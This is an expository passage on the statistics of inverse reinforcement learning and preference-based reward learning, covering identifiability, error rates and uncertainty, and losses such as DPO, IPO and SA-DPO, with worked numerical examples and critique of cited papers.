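Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this agreement extends to decisions made over many steps. With unlimited data, min-max learning and maximum likelihood select the same rewards. With finite data they still do so if the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write β for the weight on entropy, which is 1/β here.)

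The proof rests on an identity for each demonstration:

min-max loss + luck = (1/β) × negative log-likelihood of the actions.

At each step, luck is the value of the state the demonstrator reached minus the expected value of the next state given the action. It averages to zero over unlimited data, whatever policy the demonstrators follow. In a deterministic world it is always zero.

Luck in the outcomes can change the sign of the reward that min-max learning recovers. Suppose ten people choose between a safe option with reward 0 and a gamble that pays an unknown reward w half the time and 0 otherwise. Six of them gamble and two win. With β = 1, a person gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(-w/2)). Maximum likelihood sets this probability to the observed 0.6, which gives w = 0.81. Min-max learning matches the number of wins. Two wins are expected when 40% of the ten people gamble, so it gives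 w = -0.81. This negative reward implies that people dislike winning, but it results from the gamblers being slightly unlucky. With three wins, both methods give 0.81.

Maximum likelihood is still not clearly the better choice, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the min-max loss is always convex in the reward, whereas the negative log-likelihood may not be when actions have random outcomes. They leave open whether any method for such settings is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

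To keep random transitions tractable, the 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues weights each path by its probability times its exponentiated reward. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of +2 and -2, and the safe option gives 0. The gamble's weight is (e² + e^(-2))/2, or about 3.76, against 1 for the safe option, so the model predicts that 79% of people gamble. Maximum causal entropy instead compares expected rewards, which are equal, and predicts 50%. If people do choose evenly, fitting the 2008 model would wrongly suggest that they dislike the gamble.

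A second part of the theorem shows that fitting any class of policies by maximum likelihood (log-loss) is equivalent to min-max learning with the rewards (1/β) log p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. Unrestricted rewards can therefore reproduce any policy that gives every action positive probability, including one that results from habit or error, so a perfect fit to behaviour is not evidence that people were pursuing the fitted reward.

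### Noise in the recorded decisions

Sometimes people choose well but the record of their decisions is noisy. In inverse optimisation, each person solves an optimisation problem with an unknown parameter θ, and we observe the solution plus an error. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, 2015) separate the same two goals, calling an estimate risk consistent if its predictions approach the best that the model allows, and estimation consistent if it approaches the true θ.

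They prove that two earlier convex methods achieve neither. Both methods choose θ so that the observed decisions violate the conditions for an optimum as little as possible. One uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which combine the slope of the objective with the constraints. The other uses a variational inequality, which requires that no small move toward another permitted decision improves the objective.

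In the counterexample, a person chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimise

x² - (θ + u)x,

where u is a known input, equally likely to be 0 or 20. The true θ is 10, and θ can range from 0 to 10. When u = 0, the best choice is 5, and when u = 20, it is the upper limit, 10. The record adds an error of +1 or -1 with equal probability, so we observe 4 or 6 in the first case and 9 or 11 in the second.

When u = 20, the best choice is 10 for every permitted θ, so these observations contain no information about θ. They still affect the convex methods' estimates, because an observation of 9 counts as stopping short of the limit, and a smaller θ makes that appear less suboptimal. As the data grow, the variational inequality method converges to θ = 9.84 and the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker method to θ = 6.59.

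The perceptron loss has a similar weakness, because it measures how much less reward the observed plan earns than the best one. Aswani and colleagues argue that the error should be in units of the decision, since the noise affects the decision. Their method minimises the average squared distance between the observed decision and the one that θ predicts. In the example it converges to θ = 10.

This correction makes the problem harder to solve. Finding the best θ is NP-hard in general, even if every person's own problem is convex. Aswani and colleagues prove this by encoding another hard problem, approximating a three-dimensional table of numbers by products of three vectors. They also offer two practical algorithms that are consistent under further conditions. One searches over a grid of parameter values and suits problems with at most four or five parameters. The other averages out much of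 the noise by smoothing the observed decisions across similar inputs, then uses the optimality conditions to fit θ to the smoothed decisions.

The smoothing method needs enough data to work well. In one simulation with a deliberately wrong model, these were the average prediction errors in excess of the noise:

| Method | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
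| Smoothing first | 0.418 | 0.247 | 0.066 |
| Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions | 0.365 | 0.454 | 0.521 |
| Variational inequality | 0.347 | 0.252 | 0.260 |

Both inconsistent methods did better than smoothing with ten observations, but smoothing did much better than either with a thousand. The method based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions did worse with a thousand observations than with ten.

Aswani and colleagues also modelled thermostat settings in a university building as a compromise between comfort and energy use. After 1,000 observations, the consistent grid search had a mean squared error of 1.31 on new settings, compared with about 2.2 for both convex methods. The true reasons behind the settings are unknown, so this tests prediction but not whether the method recovers the parameters.

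People may also settle for a decision that is good enough. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, estimates how suboptimal the decisions are together with the parameters. He shows that earlier approaches to this problem are inconsistent when the recorded decisions are noisy and proves that his own is consistent under mild conditions.

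### When demonstrators want different things

Disagreement between people causes a problem that more data and better records can't solve. For example, suppose three routes have features (scenic value, speed) of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Half the drivers take the scenic route, half take the fast one, and nobody takes the compromise.

A linear reward with weights w1 and w2 gives the first two routes rewards of w1 and w2 and the compromise their average, (w1 + w2)/2, so the compromise can never rank below both. Log-loss is lowest when the expected features match the observed average, (0.5, 0.5), which requires w1 = w2. All three routes then have the same reward, and the model predicts the unused route a third of the time.

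The best fit gives the compromise some probability even when one group is much larger. If 90% of drivers take the scenic route and 10% take the fast one, that probability is 15%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with linear rewards, min-max learning approaches the closest distribution the model can represent, even if no reward explains the behaviour. In the evenly divided case, that distribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log(3/2), about 0.41, from the true one, and extra demonstrations cannot reduce this divergence.

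With more possible compromises, the model's predictions can be much worse. Suppose a trip has ten stretches, each with a scenic and a fast option. Half the drivers always choose the scenic option and the rest always choose the fast one. If rewards add up over the stretches, the best fit gives all 1,024 combinations equal probability, so the two routes that people use have a combined probability of only 0.2%.

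The hinge has the same difficulty in the three-route example. With the 0-1 cost and linear rewards, a small reward difference d between the scenic and fast routes raises the expected loss from 1 to 1 + d/4, so the hinge leaves all three routes tied. With a cost based on feature differences, the tie doesn't harm prediction because all three routes have the same expected cost. The compromise is half wrong for every driver, and each of the other routes is completely wrong for half of them.

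Ziebart and colleagues point out that a learner who matches the demonstrators' average features earns as much as they do on average under any linear reward. This doesn't guarantee that the learner serves each driver as well as that driver's own route does. In this example, always taking the compromise would also match the average features. For a driver who values only scenery, the pooled demonstrations and the learner both earn 0.5 on average, while that driver's own route earns 1.

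One remedy is to add a feature that is present only in the compromise. Minimizing log-loss can then lower the compromise's reward until its probability is almost zero, which reproduces the observed choices. But the resulting reward doesn't describe any individual driver. It ranks the compromise last, although a driver who wants only scenery would prefer it to the fast route.

A mixture model instead assumes several groups, each with its own reward. If half the drivers are in a group with weights (10, 0) and half are in a group with weights (0, 10), the compromise has a probability of only 0.7% and ranks second in both groups. However, the training loss is no longer convex in the rewards, so training may stop at a poor local minimum.

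The data may also fail to identify the groups. If each driver appears only once, an even split could come from two groups with firm preferences or from a single group that is indifferent between the two extremes and dislikes the compromise. Repeated trips by the same driver can distinguish these cases, because drivers with firm preferences keep taking the same route while indifferent ones switch. If the records include each driver's identity, adding it to the input removes much of the conflict.

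Even a correct mixture does not determine which route to recommend to everyone. Averaging the two groups' rewards gives each of the three routes a value of 5. Choosing among them requires deciding how to weigh the groups, for example whether to favour the route that gives neither group a reward of zero.

### When the model of choice is wrong

Log-loss can also recover the wrong reward from people who agree with each other, if they do not choose the way the model assumes. Ziebart and colleagues show why this assumption matters with three paths that have the same start and the same reward. Two share their first road, and the third takes a different one. A softmax over whole paths gives each path a probability of 1/3. A softmax over actions, which compares the best path available after each turn, gives the third path 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

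Now suppose C is the path that leaves by another road, and people take it 40% of the time and A and B 30% each. The path model gives C a reward 0.29 higher than the others. The action model gives A and B a reward 0.41 higher than C, because 60% of people choose the road that A and B share. Both models, fitted by log-loss, match the choice probabilities exactly, but the path model ranks C above A and B while the action model ranks it below them.

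The path model can go wrong when some plans are near-copies of each other, which economists call the red bus, blue bus problem. In the earlier example, B and C share eight of their ten segments. If roadworks closed C, a softmax would divide C's drivers between A and B in proportion to their existing shares, giving A 57% of the traffic. But most of C's drivers would probably move to B, the route most like their own, and if they all did, B would have 60%. The hinge rewards, which put B ahead of A, would then predict the new majority correctly, but only because the cost happened to group similar routes together.

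Demonstrators who don't know about an option can also look as if they dislike it. Suppose only 30% of drivers know that route C exists, and all of them take it because it is the best. The other drivers have never heard of C, so 40% of all drivers take A and 30% take B. The probabilities are again 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and log-loss ranks C joint last.

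## How much can the fitted loss say about uncertainty in the reward?

Suppose 60 of 100 drivers take route A and 40 take route B. If drivers choose by a softmax with β = 1, minimising log-loss gives A a reward advantage of log(60/40), or 0.41. Three things remain uncertain. Drivers vary, so we cannot be sure which route the next one will take. With only 100 drivers, the true advantage could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. When choices have later consequences, many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. More data of the same kind reduces only the error in the estimated advantage.

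### The spread of the choices

Log-loss recovers the share of drivers on each route if the model can represent it, whereas the hinge with the 0-1 cost gives the same scores for a 60% and a 90% majority. But log-loss does not explain why choices vary. Economists fit the same softmax in dynamic discrete choice models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes their usual interpretation, in which each person chooses the best option using information that the observer lacks. For example, a driver might take B because they have to stop at a school, and the choice looks random to an observer who doesn't know about the stop. In maximum entropy models, people instead trade reward against an entropy bonus, which makes their behaviour random even when nothing is hidden. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice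 Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) explains that the two accounts give the same formula if the hidden influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution.

The difference matters when we ask what drivers would lose from a change. Suppose they split evenly between two routes and the city closes one. If the split comes from hidden reasons, each driver had been picking the better route for that day, and drivers lose log 2, or about 0.69, in reward on average. If they were choosing at random between equally good routes, they lose nothing, even though the choice data are the same in both cases.

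### Standard errors from the curvature

Let θ be the reward advantage of A and p = 1/(1 + exp(-θ)) the probability of choosing it. The log-likelihood of the 100 choices is

60 log p + 40 log(1 - p),

and its second derivative with respect to θ is -100p(1 - p). The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the fewer values of θ fit the data nearly as well as the best one. For n drivers, the standard error is

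1/√(n p(1 - p)).

| Drivers taking A, out of 100 | Estimated advantage | Standard error | 95% interval for the advantage | Same interval as a share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 50% to 69% |
| 90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 1.54 to 2.85 | 82% to 95% |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.01 | 2.63 to 6.57 | 93% to 99.9% |

Here, the error in the estimated reward grows as the choices become less varied. When 99 of the 100 drivers take A, the next choice is easy to predict, but the size of A's advantage is hard to estimate because it depends on how rare the exceptions are. If all 100 take A, the estimated advantage is infinite.

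The likelihood also gives a Bayesian posterior over rewards. Exponentiating the negative log-loss recovers the probability of the observed choice, and by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the product of these probabilities and a prior. With a flat prior and enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. For several parameters, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total log-loss replaces the squared standard error. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a posterior over rewards to plan well across the plausible rewards and to collect further demonstrations where they would reduce the uncertainty most.

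Both the standard errors and the posterior assume that the choice model is right. In the earlier example of a trip with ten stretches, half the drivers always take the scenic option and half always take the fast one. A model that adds up rewards over stretches treats each trip as ten independent choices, although each driver has made only one. With 100 drivers, the curvature implies a standard error of 0.06 for the reward difference per stretch, but the actual standard error is 0.20.

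A more general formula corrects this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall from classical statistics that the estimate has a covariance of approximately

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the curvature of the expected loss and G is the covariance of the loss gradient across demonstrations. When log-loss is fitted to a correct model with β = 1, G equals H and the formula reduces to the inverse curvature. In the ten-stretch example, H is 2.5 and G is 25. The correction makes the error bars honest about the best-fitting reward, but that reward still does not describe either group of drivers.

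### Why the hinge has no posterior by default

We can also exponentiate the negative hinge loss and multiply it by a prior, but this is not an application of Bayes' rule. For two routes with score difference v, the values of exp(-loss) for the two possible choices add up to 0.74 at v = 0 and 1.14 at v = 1, whereas probabilities would add up to 1 for every v. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) therefore describes the exponentiated hinge as a pseudo-likelihood. *Mean field variational Bayesian inference for support vector machine classification* (2013) distinguishes versions of the Bayesian support vector machine that include the missing normalising constant from versions that ignore it.

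Ignoring the constant can produce extreme confidence. When 60 of 100 drivers take A, the total hinge loss is 100 - 20v for v between -1 and 1, and 40(1 + v) above that. With a flat prior, the exponentiated negative loss peaks sharply at v = 1 and gives negative values of v a total probability of about one in 700 million. With the same prior, the log-loss posterior gives about a 2% probability that B is really the more popular route.

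Part of the problem is that a loss has no natural scale. Doubling the hinge does not change its minimiser but makes the exponentiated version much narrower. In this example, multiplying the hinge by 0.17 would reproduce the 2%. If 90 drivers had taken A, the factor would have to be 0.48 to match the log-loss posterior's probability for B, so no single scale works for both cases.

*General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) treats the scale separately from the loss and the prior, and estimates it from the data. The calculation uses first and second derivatives, so the hinge must be smoothed beforehand. The resulting posterior matches a measure of statistical information, but its 95% intervals may not contain the right value 95% of the time. The paper also offers a bootstrap that needs no scale but cannot use a prior.

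Even good error bars would measure uncertainty about the wrong quantity. If we repeatedly resample the 100 drivers and refit the hinge, the score difference is 1 in about 97% of the resamples and -1 in about 2%, with exact ties in the rest. This helps us judge which route has the majority, but it gives no range for the size of the majority or for the reward.

### How fast the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper proves how quickly estimation error falls for min-max reward learning, which coincides with maximum likelihood when every action has only one possible result. If θ̂ is the estimate from n demonstrations and θ* is the best parameter vector with unlimited data, the paper bounds

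(θ̂ - θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ - θ*).

This is the squared parameter error weighted by the curvature H, and it falls as 1/n. The parameter error therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Earlier results bounded the excess loss only at the slower rate of 1/√n, or gave guarantees for the parameters only if demonstrators visited every state often enough.

The theorem assumes independent demonstrations, bounded weights, and rewards that are linear in a fixed list of bounded features. It also assumes that H is strictly positive in every direction, so that any change to the weights changes behaviour. The number of demonstrations, n, must exceed a threshold, which is higher when the loss is flatter in its flattest direction. The choice model can be wrong, but θ* is then only the closest fit.

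With d features, a correct model, β = 1 and deterministic outcomes, the average weighted squared error is about d/n. In other cases an "effective dimension" replaces d. In the ten-stretch example it is 10, although there is only one parameter to estimate, because G is ten times H. Random outcomes can also raise it. If 60% of people choose the earlier gamble that pays off half the time, the effective dimension is 3.5 for min-max learning and 1 for maximum likelihood, so min-max learning needs about 3.5 times as many people for the same accuracy.

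Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound for correct models, which shows that the rate is close to the best possible. Suppose we already know the true parameters to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. If n is large enough, then for any estimator, some parameters in that neighbourhood give at least an even chance that its weighted squared error exceeds a constant times d/n. This matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic.

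The guarantee covers only the weighted error, so the reward itself can still be uncertain. In the table above, the weighted squared error is about 0.01 in every row, but the standard error of the reward is five times as large when 99 drivers agree as when 60 do. Errors in a direction with little curvature barely affect the fitted choice probabilities, so they add little to the weighted error. But they can matter a great deal if we add the learned reward to another one, such as a toll.

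Estimating a flexible reward takes more data. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the demonstrators' choice probabilities by penalised maximum likelihood and then compute a reward from them. They allow the observations to come from one long sequence of dependent decisions, provided the influence of the starting point fades quickly. They assume β and the discount factor are known.

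If the value of each action is a smooth function of k continuous state variables, with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared reward error falls as

N^(-2s/(2s + k)),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of decisions. With s = 2 and two state variables, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data. With twelve variables it takes 16 times as much. A lower bound has the same exponent, so the slowdown comes from the problem and not from this particular method.

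The error in this result is the distance to the reward the method picks, which has the smallest average square among all the rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly. Belomestny and colleagues say explicitly that this selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

### What unlimited data leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity there is. A person in state s takes action a with probability π(a|s), receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s, a). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The person is soft-optimal, which means maximising expected discounted reward plus 1/β times entropy. Even if we know π, P, γ and β perfectly, every reward of the form

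r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) - γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) v(s')

produces the behaviour π, whatever function v we choose. No other reward does. The function v turns out to be the value of each state to the person, and choices do not reveal it.

This is because n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n(k - 1) independent numbers. That leaves n values undetermined, one for each state.

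The terms containing v are called potential shaping, and they work like a refundable deposit. Suppose people are either in town or at the coast, and each day they stay or move, doing each half the time. With γ = 0.9, the following two rewards both explain this behaviour perfectly.

| Choice | Plain reward | Reward with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the coast | 0 | -9 |
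| Stay at the coast | 0 | 1 |
| Return to town | 0 | 10 |

Under the second reward, a person loses 9 on going to the coast and gains 10 on leaving. Since 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today, the two cancel out if the person leaves the next day. Each extra day there adds 1, which makes up for the delay in gaining the 10. The method of Belomestny and colleagues would choose the plain reward because its average square is zero, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

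*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the reward can depend on the next state, soft-optimal behaviour also leaves open how an action's reward is divided among the possible next states. A guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same average, so they lead to the same choices.

These ambiguities also appear in the curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the directions in which H is zero are exactly the parameter changes that leave behaviour the same. Their 1/n theorem excludes such directions by assumption. A Bayesian posterior can include them, but its uncertainty in those directions comes only from the prior. If our prior for the size of the deposit has a standard deviation of 5 and is independent of our beliefs about the choice probabilities, the posterior standard deviation is still 5 after a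 million observed choices.

Some quantities are the same under every compatible reward. van der Laan and colleagues show that the log choice probabilities, used as if they were the reward, give the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. In the example, going to the coast and staying there forever has the same value as staying in town under both rewards. Their method gives valid confidence intervals for such differences without first identifying the reward, even with flexible machine-learning models. To estimate the reward itself, they have to add a normalisation, such as zero reward for one reference action in every state. Setting both "stay" rewards to zero would select the plain reward in the table, which is correct only if there is no deposit.

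### Learning from a second environment

The two rewards lead to different behavior when the discount factor changes. Under the deposit reward, the log-odds of moving to the coast are 10γ - 9. For people with γ = 0.5 this is -4, so they would move only 1.8% of the time. Getting 10 back tomorrow no longer makes up for losing 9 today. Under the plain reward they would still move half the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two soft-optimal people have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Subtracting one person's log-probabilities from the other's eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine one of the value functions up to a constant, the reward is also known up to a constant.

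In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a necessary and sufficient condition that a computer can check. A matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities must have rank 2n - 1, where n is the number of states. If only the discount factor changes, the condition holds when the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways, as they do in the coast example.

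Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate answer with finite data. Suppose we know the behaviour at γ = 0.9 exactly and observe 100 choices by people who move half the time at another discount factor. The standard error for the size of the deposit is 0.5 if that factor is 0.5 and 20 if it is 0.89. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities lead to large errors in the reward.

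Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that changes independently of actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. If drivers hate rain equally on every route, it does not affect which one they take. This ambiguity does not matter for predicting routes, but it does for judging how well off the drivers are.

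The method also requires both groups to have the same reward, which is hard to verify. Patient and impatient people may like different things. van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because choices do not identify it without extra assumptions.

Often there is no second environment to observe. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little over time. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used those estimates to simulate lower taxes. The simulations suggested that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most people better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Predictions like these depend on the assumed form of the reward as well as on the fit to past purchases.

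### Demonstrators who always choose the best action

A perfectly consistent demonstrator is less informative about the reward than a noisy one. As β grows, a soft-optimal person becomes greedy and takes the best action every time, so an advantage of 0.01 and an advantage of 100 produce the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward fits any greedy behaviour, as does a reward that is positive for the chosen action and zero for every other action.

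With noisy demonstrators, the frequency of the less popular choice measures how much worse it is, provided the softmax model is right. To learn the same thing from greedy demonstrators, we have to change the situation. For example, we could raise a toll on route A until a driver switches to B, and the toll at that point would measure how much the driver preferred A. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh that uses well-chosen environments in this way to recover rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

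### Reward scale and β

Softmax probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. The 60-40 split between routes gives A an advantage of 0.41 if β = 1, but 4.1 if β = 0.1 and 0.041 if β = 10, so we cannot tell a careful driver with a mild preference from a careless driver with a strong one. Observing more environments does not help, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged in all of them. The result about two environments avoids this problem by assuming β is known. van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting it to 1, which fixes the unit of reward but adds no information about the drivers.

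The convention causes trouble when we compare people's rewards. Suppose one driver takes the scenic route 90% of the time and another takes the fast route 60% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the first driver's preference looks more than five times as strong, and the scenic route has the higher total reward. If the second driver is ten times as careless (β = 0.1), the fast route has the higher total.

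Ratios within one person's reward do not have this problem. If a minute of delay lowers a driver's score by 0.2 and a euro of toll lowers it by 0.5, the driver will accept up to 2.5 minutes of delay to save a euro, whatever β is. A feature with a known unit, such as money or time, is therefore useful, although comparing people in euros still assumes that a euro matters equally to each of them.

We cannot answer any of these questions from a good fit alone. Both rewards in the coast example predict that people move half the time, so both would pass any probability calibration test on new data from the same setting. To read that probability from the scores, we need a loss, such as log-loss but not the hinge, that is strictly proper once we convert scores to probabilities. But to find out whether people at the coast are waiting for a deposit, we would have to change the refund or the discount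 factor and see whether they behave differently.

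## Do the same conclusions hold for rewards learned from pairwise comparisons?

For a single pair of options, the two-label results still hold. Both the hinge and the log-loss identify the option people choose more often, but only the log-loss recovers how much more often they choose it. Problems arise again when each option has one score that must fit many comparisons at once, especially if the people making them disagree.

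### How language models learn from pairs

Chatbot developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better. Choosing is easier than writing a good response, but each choice gives at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*).

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y' with probability

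1/(1 + exp(-u)), where u = r(x, y) - r(x, y').

This is a softmax over two options. The standard training method is maximum likelihood (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *ChARM*). For each comparison, it minimises log(1 + exp(-u)), where u is now the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref. If λ is the weight on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, the best policy is

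π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by solving this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the logistic loss with the log-ratio and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

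### Three losses for one comparison

Other methods keep the log-ratios or log-probabilities but change the loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) as a hinge loss and IPO (identity preference optimisation) as a squared loss, (u - μ)², which pulls the score difference towards a target μ. With μ = 1 and a hinge margin of 1, these score differences minimise the expected loss for one pair:

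| Share of people preferring A to B | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100% | grows without limit | 1 or more | 1 |

All three losses recover the majority preference. With the squared loss, the reward difference also measures the strength of that preference. It equals μ(2q - 1) when a share q prefers A to B, which is not the Bradley-Terry reward difference. This matters once there is a third response. Suppose 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up, so 94% prefer A to C, and logistic rewards of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 fit all three pairs exactly. With μ = 1, the squared loss would need differences of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88, which no three scores can provide. If each pair is equally common, the best fit puts A only 0.49 above B, which implies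 that 75% prefer A instead of 80%.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of the squared loss. Many data sets contain only one judgement for each pair, so a flexible model can treat every preference as unanimous. The logistic loss then keeps pushing the scores apart, while the squared loss stops once the gap between them reaches its target. Mohri and Zhong describe IPO as a way to prevent this overfitting.

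### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Mohri and Zhong argue that none of the standard losses gives a useful guarantee for neural networks. They apply the 0-1 cost to the order of each pair and look for an H-consistency bound, in which a single function Γ of the excess loss bounds the excess error for every model in the class and every distribution of comparisons.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the class:

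- For any ε above zero, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by less than ε in every model of the class.
- For any pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class includes a model that scores everything zero. A tie counts as preferring the first response listed.

The proof uses a single pair of responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model. Everyone prefers the second response, and some model ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is 0. The all-zero model produces a tie, which counts as choosing the first response, so its error is 1. But its loss is close to the lowest possible, because no model can separate the two responses by more than ε. With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, its excess loss is at most 0.005.

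As ε shrinks, with a new pair each time, the excess loss tends to zero while the excess error stays at 1. A function Γ that is continuous at zero and gives a valid bound in all these cases must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, which is uninformative because an error rate never exceeds 1.

The tie rule simplifies the proof but is not essential. By the second assumption, applied to the opposite preference, some model ranks the pair in the wrong order with excess logistic loss of at most 0.01 when ε = 0.01. The proof relies on requiring a single guarantee for all distributions, which allows a harder pair for each smaller ε. For any fixed pair in the proof, exact minimisation still gives the correct order. The theorem therefore rules out a uniform rate, which is a weaker conclusion than Fisher inconsistency.

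A logistic loss near zero guarantees a low ranking error, because every misranked comparison has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.07, the model misranks at most about 10% of comparisons. The stronger claim in Mohri and Zhong's abstract, that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, is therefore false for the logistic loss. The counterexample does not support this claim, because the loss there is near 0.69.

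It is also unclear whether language models satisfy the first assumption. Mohri and Zhong say they do, because the models' scores vary continuously. But Mohri and Zhong also prove that the logistic loss is consistent on a finite set of noise-free comparisons if a model can rank them all correctly and multiply its scores by any positive number. Such scaling can make the differences between scores as large as we like, so the scores no longer have to be nearly equal.

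The worry is still reasonable for a model with limited capacity. A model that represents text crudely would encode "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" similarly, though the difference could matter greatly. A small average loss over millions of other comparisons would not guarantee that the model ranks that pair correctly.

### Adding a margin

The difficulty goes away if every model in the class gives the two items in each pair scores that differ by at least γ. The excess error is then at most 1/γ times the excess logistic loss, apart from the usual corrections for a restricted class. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the γ condition is too strict for neural networks. A continuous score difference cannot change sign without passing through zero, so a model that met the condition could never reverse a preference along a continuous range of inputs.

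Their practical remedy puts the margin in the loss instead:

log(1 + exp(γ - u)).

The new bound has an extra term, the margin approximation gap, which measures how far the class falls short of the required margin. For the pair in the negative proof, this term is close to 1, so the new bound also allows an error rate of 100%. The negative proof also applies to the shifted loss, because it assumes only that the loss is continuous and never rises as u grows. Mohri and Zhong's theorems do not establish their claim that the margin is necessary for consistency.

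They also propose SA-DPO, or structure-aware DPO, which makes the margin proportional to a distance between the two responses, so near-synonyms get a small margin and very different responses get a large one. The resulting loss is the softmax-margin loss for two outputs, with the distance as the task cost.

In the main experiments, they compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. They set SimPO's margin to 0.7 and scaled SA-DPO's so that it averaged about 0.7. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, with five runs each. These are the shares of test pairs ranked correctly:

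| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are consistent, and the gain on the most ambiguous pairs is large compared with the variation between runs. To test response quality, Mohri and Zhong generated answers to 200 held-out prompts and used PairRM, an automatic judge, to compare SA-DPO's answers with DPO's. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons (95% interval about 52% to 65%). Mohri and Zhong report no such comparison with SimPO, so the result does not show that an adaptive margin improves responses more than a fixed one.

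Two smaller experiments fit the theory less well than Mohri and Zhong suggest. They trained on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, expecting DPO to learn spurious differences and SA-DPO to require less separation. The loss fell to 0.17 under DPO and 0.003 under SA-DPO. But the average score difference was 1.70 under DPO and 6.32 under SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the responses more, even though it was designed to avoid separating them.

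The other experiment compared losses on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, with a required margin of 1. Accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubed hinge. Mohri and Zhong attribute this ranking to how steeply each loss penalises large violations. A score of 99.7% on subjective human judgements probably reflects memorised training labels, which would include the annotators' mistakes.

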